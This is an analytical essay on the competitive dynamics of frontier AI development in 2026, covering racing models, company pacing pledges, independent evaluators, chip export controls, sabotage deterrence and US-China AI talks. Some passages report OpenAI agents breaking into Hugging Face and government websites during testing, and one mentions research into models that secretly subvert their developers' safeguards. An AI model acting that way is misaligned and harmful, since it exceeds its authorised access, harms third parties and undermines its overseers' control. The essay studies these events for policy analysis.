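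AI companies have taken the lead from one another many times. New methods such as reasoning models have given trailing companies openings, because a company that was behind in the old method could do well in the new one. Automated research could create more of these openings if it keeps producing surprising methods. If it instead produces steady, small improvements that build on one another, the company with the most chips would be hard to overtake.

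When a leader withholds its models, it creates the kind of delay that lets a rival leapfrog it. As that delay shrinks to zero in the patent model, rivals compete only if they are exactly level. *Preemption Games with Private Information* studies races in which companies keep their progress secret, and finds that stronger patents do not necessarily lead them to disclose more. Secrecy usually makes it harder for outsiders to check a leader, but it may give a trailing company enough hope to keep competing.

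### Whether investors would keep paying

The patent model has a single prize at the end, whereas AI companies sell products throughout the race. Suppose it costs $100 billion to stay in the race, the winner earns $1 trillion, and a trailing company has a 5% chance of winning. If losers earn nothing, the company's expected earnings are $50 billion, and investors should refuse to fund it. If a loser can still earn $70 billion from selling a second-best model, expected earnings rise to about $117 billion, and the company becomes worth funding. In one respect, a trailing company also gains more than the leader from a better product, because it wins over the leader's customers, while some of the leader's new sales replace its own old ones.

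Investors were still funding companies other than the leader in 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in one round. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as the largest in history. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

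Anthropic was at or near the front, so its flotation shows only that investors will accept a company giving up part of a lead. They might treat a company a year behind very differently. Index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares on the day it announced that it was delaying its next model, so the rise of about 7% that morning is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Google is a trailing company that doesn't need to persuade investors, because it pays for its AI out of the profits of its parent company, Alphabet. It can keep competing long after an independent company would have run out of money. In September, Alberto expected in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other companies would find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's autumn releases are some evidence against this, at least in coding.

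Independent companies are more exposed because investors act on what they expect. If investors believe that the leader's research is about to accelerate beyond reach, they may stop paying for a rival's chips while the rival is only three months behind. The rival would then fall further behind for lack of chips, even if the investors were wrong.

### When close rivals make a leader careless

A rival close enough to restrain the leader may also tempt it to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by being more capable or by choosing less safety.

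The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Here e is the enmity between the teams, which ranges from 0, when they don't care who wins, to 1, when each regards another team's success as no better than a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. Its level of safety is

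s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. At this level, the second team could win only by taking so much risk that winning would gain it nothing. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If it is 0.5 ahead, the chance falls to 50%, and if it is 1 ahead, there is no need to take any risk.

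The risk also depends on the number of teams and on what they know. The table uses the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with a maximum capability of 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

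With these values, more teams, more hostility and more information all increase the risk. Information does so because a team that knows it is weak, or that another team is right behind it, has more reason to cut corners. Some of these patterns change with other values. For instance, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

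Nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out customers, regulators and lawsuits, any of which could punish carelessness before the race ends. But the basic mechanism is plausible, and AI companies describe their own situation in much the same way.

A larger omission is that the model ignores what the winner does after it succeeds. In the model, a careful win by the leader is a good outcome for the leader and, unless enmity is high, for everyone else. Someone who worries that the leader would use its power badly has high enmity, and would be little reassured to learn that the leader's AI works as intended. A large lead can therefore make an accident less likely and abuse of power more likely.

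### What a large lead allows

In both models, a leader far enough ahead slows down, to save money in the patent race and to be safe in *Racing to the Precipice*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also links pausing to having a lead. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic has to add as its models become more capable, and it used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped this promise for when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

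If a rival catches up with Anthropic, Anthropic loses one of its reasons to stop. Its policy is voluntary, so the company also decides what counts as a significant lead. Amodei has called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A three-month lead would allow two such delays.

The faster research moves, the more progress a developer gives up by delaying. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. A six-week delay gives up about twelve weeks of old-pace progress if research moves at twice the old pace, and about fourteen months if it moves at ten times that pace. If a rival continues at that speed, the leader has much more reason to refuse to stop.

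Nothing forces a leader to give up some of its lead to work on safety, however. It may misjudge the risks or prefer to extend the lead. It also has less need to explain itself when customers can't buy a comparable product elsewhere, researchers can't find a comparable employer, and officials can't ask a second company whether its claims are true.

Anthropic first disclosed the delay to its next model in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. A leader rich enough to do without outside investors would not have to publish a prospectus. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and cannot independently confirm that Anthropic postponed it.

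### What slowed OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's later report. The first public warning therefore came from the victim, which was not competing with OpenAI to build the best model.

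*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. METR published its independent investigation on 26 August, so the published report cannot have caused the pause. METR's findings may have reached OpenAI earlier, however, and they probably helped other people understand the incident.

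Outside tests of finished models would not have prevented the breach either, because the problem arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains. Apollo tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, and it wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it has since taken on such work itself, but the timing of the incident supports it.

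OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that this followed a series of security incidents, including unauthorised access to government websites, and that it was unclear on 1 December whether the pause had ended.

There is no public evidence that a government ordered either pause. The Trump administration opposed slowing down, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't. Competitors had at most an indirect influence. Amodei's first essay appeared shortly before the September pause, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the pace of development had already been a major subject of discussion inside the company.

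Competition also gave OpenAI a reason to keep going. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay in which OpenAI says that the September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. OpenAI slowed down mainly because its agents had done things it could not defend and its own managers decided to act. This gives little reason to expect the same from a leader that has no embarrassing incident, or has one that nobody outside notices.

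### What happened to the September proposals

In his first essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments then seek wider agreements. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the essay in more general terms.

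| Company | Response in September | Reported by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Committed to embedded evaluators | Six METR researchers with access close to that of employees |
| OpenAI | Promised to do the same | Agreements with four organisations for narrower assessments |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis endorsed the essay | No comparable access reported |
| xAI | Musk endorsed the essay | No comparable access reported |

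All four companies, or their parent companies, also signed a White House accord in favour of independent evaluation, together with Meta and Nvidia.

Anthropic took about five weeks to bring in METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR's researchers got company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic can ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built.

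OpenAI took about nine weeks to sign its agreements, which are more limited. Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly subvert OpenAI's safeguards, and METR will examine behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but argues that it does not meet Altman's promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

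Even full access would have limits. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes the security specialist Jacob Krell, who argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. If research were also ten times as fast and an evaluation took nine weeks to set up, the leader would make about 21 months of progress at the old pace before the evaluators started.

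Companies had done less about the pace itself. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

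In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly short. If Claude needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, as he supposes, the waits would add only twelve weeks in total. But a rival that did not wait could use those twelve weeks to erase most of a three-month lead. A 60- to 90-day wait could erase the same lead in one or two generations, so a company that wants to stay ahead has good reason to accept the longer wait only if the law imposes it on everyone.

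OpenAI also wants limits on capability, but proposes standards shared among AI companies and gives governments no specific role. It suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

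Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but a leader could still use those models to build the next ones.

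## What states can do about a leader

A leading AI company has to obey its home state's orders even if it can ignore its competitors. Other states' options depend on whether they have AI developers of their own. A rival state that does can try to catch up, threaten the leader or bargain with it. A state with no notable developers may still make something the leader cannot do without.

### The leader's own government

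The American government's export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 took effect almost at once, which no foreign state could have managed. The controls also gave customers abroad a reason to switch to other developers. Axios reports that Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra system as free from the risk of export controls.

Export controls mainly affect who can use a model, but a leader's advantage would grow through its own research. To slow that research, the government would have to license large training runs or the use of AI agents to develop new models. It would also need inspectors who could tell whether the company was complying, and they would have as much trouble keeping up as METR's six researchers at Anthropic.

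A government can also take over the leader or merge it with its domestic rivals. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the American government shuts down the trailing American companies' most advanced projects and moves most of their compute to the leader. This lets the leader slow down and make its AI safer without losing its lead over China.

A merger like this would widen the lead over foreign rivals. Suppose the leader has ten units of chips, two domestic rivals have five each and a foreign rival has one. In the earlier example with a weak compute bottleneck, such a leader's software was about 6.5 times as efficient as the foreign rival's after three months. With all twenty domestic units, the leader's efficiency would double twice a month, and its software would be 52 times as efficient as the foreign rival's after the same period.

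The merger would also leave the leader with no rivals at home. Courts and legislators could still object, but the government would be a partner in the project they were trying to restrain. A government that wanted to preserve domestic rivals could limit how much compute one company may hold, though this would mean a smaller lead over foreign developers.

Foreign governments would notice a merged project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a congressional advisory commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They imagine the American government sending chips and top researchers to a compound in the desert. Satellites could easily find the compound and missiles could hit it, and China would have little reason to wait for the result. Mateusz adds that, as of early 2025, China's leaders had not clearly stated any intention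 to seek dominance through AI. An American project intended to beat China might therefore provoke China to start racing.

### Keeping chips from a rival

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy in November 2026, with a licence, was the H200, which is not Nvidia's most advanced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

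Chinese developers have found ways around the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, because the original controls covered chip sales but not remote access. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

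The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap in January 2026, but the bill had not passed the Senate by May. The Commerce Department later issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

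The rule also applies to chips that American companies have already exported. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign data centre may need permission if it later rents installed chips to Chinese companies. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, although American companies there are exempt if they file reports.

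If the rule cut off all the rented chips, Chinese developers would lose about a quarter of their compute. They would need about three months to make up the loss if their compute grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. They would probably take longer, since the controls also slow the growth of China's stock, but some of them will presumably find new intermediaries. American policy could also change. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

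### Keeping chips from the leader

When the leader is American, American export controls lengthen its lead. A few other countries could shorten it with their own export controls. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, although the American company Micron makes some too.

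None of these countries could easily use its position against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection. I expect these countries to bargain for access to the leader's models, or for a say in how the leader uses them, long before they refuse to supply it.

China has a similar hold over some raw materials. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry had also threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Chinese shipments of rare earths, another group of metals that industry needs, were still far below their earlier level, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space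 as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

How quickly a cut-off hurts the leader depends on what its suppliers withhold. If Taiwan stops delivering chips, the leader's stock of chips stops growing as soon as the last shipments arrive. Without Korean memory, chip production stops once manufacturers use up their reserves. Without new Dutch machines, existing factories can keep producing for years, but new ones become much harder to build.

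Even in the fastest of these cases, the leader keeps the chips it already has. The table shows what happens if all deliveries stop at once, assuming that the leader's stock would otherwise have doubled every seven months and that its research speed is proportional to its number of chips.

| Months since deliveries stopped | Leader's chips, compared with what it would have had | How far the leader is behind its own schedule |
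|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 11 days |
| 7 | 50% | 7 weeks |
| 14 | 25% | 5 months |

Suppose the leader's supplies are cut off but a rival's are not. A rival that is three months behind, and would otherwise have stayed three months behind, catches up in about ten months. A rival seven months behind needs about 17 months, and one 14 months behind needs about 27. The leader's government could delay this further by merging its domestic developers. If the merger doubled the leader's chips, it would make up for the first seven months of missing deliveries.

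A supplier could act much faster if it could switch off chips it had already sold. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making smuggled chips useless by designing chips to stop working unless they are regularly reauthorised. Whoever issued the authorisations could stop a leader within days by withholding them. But American companies design most of these chips, so the American government would be much more likely than Taiwan's to control the switch. It would gain a powerful check on its own companies and on any country that used their chips, but other countries would still need another way to check the United States.

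### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic's policy essay *2028* supports tighter controls by describing two versions of that year. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. If an American company makes an advance as large as Claude Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American officials and companies use that time to fix software flaws and set international rules, and most of the world buys American AI.

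In the other version, Chinese developers are only a few months behind because they still rent American chips, copy American models and use those models for research. Their AI is slightly worse but cheaper, and China adopts it faster, including in its armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world. Anthropic argues that a close race would lead companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions, and that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed if the United States has a large lead.

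Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar argument in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays. He thought a country with a two-month lead would have no time for caution, but one with a two-year lead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe. He argued that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and on who may have the technology. In return, the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

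Aschenbrenner doubted that an earlier treaty would hold. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so a country that secretly built more would have gained little. A country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months were enough.

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner disagree about how much chip controls can achieve. Aschenbrenner thought China could make good enough chips at two or three times the cost and build power stations faster than the United States. He worried more that China would steal the leading companies' methods. Anthropic, writing two years later, considers chips the main limit on Chinese AI. Huawei's low chip output so far supports Anthropic's view.

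A policy that keeps China 12 to 24 months behind also prevents the foreign developers best able to defend against a leader that misuses its power from doing so. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years could let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. Americans and everyone else would then have to rely on the leader's own courts, voters and officials to restrain it.

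Those domestic checks could fail too. Anthropic observes that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this need. AI could do the same for an elected government that decided to ignore its courts. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner would answer that an American lead is still much better than a Chinese one. That is a reasonable view if one country is bound to dominate, but a weaker argument for trying to dominate if the two countries could keep each other in check.

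China would also have good reason to doubt the promise in Aschenbrenner's deal, because it could no longer enforce the promise once the United States was able to destroy China's missiles. If Chinese leaders expected this, they would do better to act while they still could. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger in a footnote, where he writes that everybody would have a strong incentive to disable the other side's data centres in the limited period before the leader pulled away for good.

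A two-year lead might also be less decisive than Aschenbrenner expects. He cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. Mateusz points to the later American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where a much stronger country failed to get the political result it wanted. A leader might defeat China's army and still be unable to govern China. It could then have taken the risks of a race without gaining the control it wanted.

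### Deterrence by sabotage

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Wang expect rival states to disable any project to build a dominant AI before it is finished, by force if necessary. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that a country launching a nuclear attack could expect to be destroyed in return.

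The threat could come from any state capable of carrying it out, in practice mainly the United States and China. It applies when a state believes that a rival could gain dominance through its AI project or lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses: spying, secret sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, missile strikes on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

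Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to be stable because attacking a data centre is much easier than protecting it. No country can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and a rival could interfere during construction. A leader that expects to lose its project has little reason to start it.

To preserve this balance, they want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that neither side could attack without fear of retaliation.

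All of this assumes a rival can see what the leader is doing. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues say that intelligence agencies can spy on AI developers, and that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing any secrets. They call this idea speculative, and a rival would first have to trust the AI inspector.

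It is also hard to say when a project has gone too far. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz argues that superintelligence is much harder to define than a nuclear bomb, so leaders would be tempted to pretend that nothing important was happening. The clearest threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy* is fully autonomous AI research, but a developer may get there gradually from research that people do with AI's help. Claude took on more of Anthropic's research over several months, for example, and no single day would have been an obvious time for a rival to issue an ultimatum. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that setting thresholds has no final solution and that states would have to keep revisiting the problem as AI changes.

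A leader could also hide its project or spread it over many places. Mowshowitz points out that AI developers have made little effort to conceal or protect their work so far, but some states have hidden weapons programmes or placed military targets among civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that advanced AI needs very many chips, which are hard to hide, and that their AI inspectors could help if this changes. It may change fairly soon, because if algorithms continue to become three times as efficient every year, a project that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years.

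The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks would probably be enough, that countries can build data centres far from cities, and that a ladder of responses known to everybody would make a limited attack less likely to look like the start of a larger one. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. We should expect such resistance if the leader's AI becomes much better at protecting computers.

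A few months of sabotage could matter a great deal, although Mowshowitz doubts it would achieve much. If sabotage stops the leader for three months while the rival's research continues, the leader's time lead shrinks by three months, however fast either is moving. But the leader would probably sabotage the rival's project in return, so both would lose time and the gap would hardly change. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this has an advantage over an ordinary race, because both countries slow down, but that deterrence is unlikely to stop progress for good.

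The leader also has to believe the threat. Mowshowitz points out that North Korea bet, correctly, that nobody would do what was needed to stop it from building nuclear weapons. MAIM is therefore most credible when a nuclear power threatens a huge project that openly aims at dominance. It is much less credible against a company whose research speeds up gradually inside the same data centres that serve its customers.

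### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their governments could not agree on a name for the talks. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American announcement called them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese announcement called them an AI dialogue. The two sides promised to hold the next exchange by the end of November.

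Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would run the channel or what would happen after a warning.

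VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several experts on what a channel for the two countries to share AI incidents would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and they would probably need technical staff. He suggested one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

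Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not take major military action on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general account by China's state news agency, in which Xi called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Press reports of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

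These agreements could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick warning might persuade China that it was not an act of war. But the agreements do not limit how fast either country develops AI or let either inspect the other's data centres, so they do not restrain a leader that has made no mistakes. Bessent also said American companies had to keep their technological lead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could currently agree on.

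### Which measures work in time

The leading American companies are usually about three months apart, and Chinese developers lag by roughly seven months. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese lag would be up to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones closely. A measure that takes longer than the lead comes too late to stop the leader from using its present system while nobody else has an equal one.

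| Measure | Time needed | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order by the home state | Days | In time | In time | In time |
| Takeover or merger by the home state | Days for the order, months to combine the work | Order only | Probably in time | In time |
| New export control on a rival | About 13 months | Too late | Too late | Just in time |
| Stopping the leader's chip deliveries | 10, 17 or 27 months to cancel the lead | Too late | Too late | Too late |
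| Cyber sabotage | Days, after long preparation | In time | In time if the leader's defences are still weak | Doubtful |
| Missile strike | Hours, if a government dares | In time | In time | In time unless the leader can stop missiles |
| Verified limits on pace | About 30 months | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The time estimate for export controls runs from the House vote on rented chips in January 2026 to the end of the 90-day licensing period in February 2027. Such a control can extend an American lead, but it does not restrain the leader. The time estimate for verified limits is based on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which took two and a half years to negotiate. Satellites could check much of that treaty, but verifying an AI agreement would require people or machines inside data centres.

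Governments could shorten some of these times by starting before a large gap opens between the leading developers. They could pass a licensing law, train inspectors and agree on which incidents to report. Stopping chip deliveries would still be slow to take effect however well a government prepared, because the leader would keep using the chips it already had.
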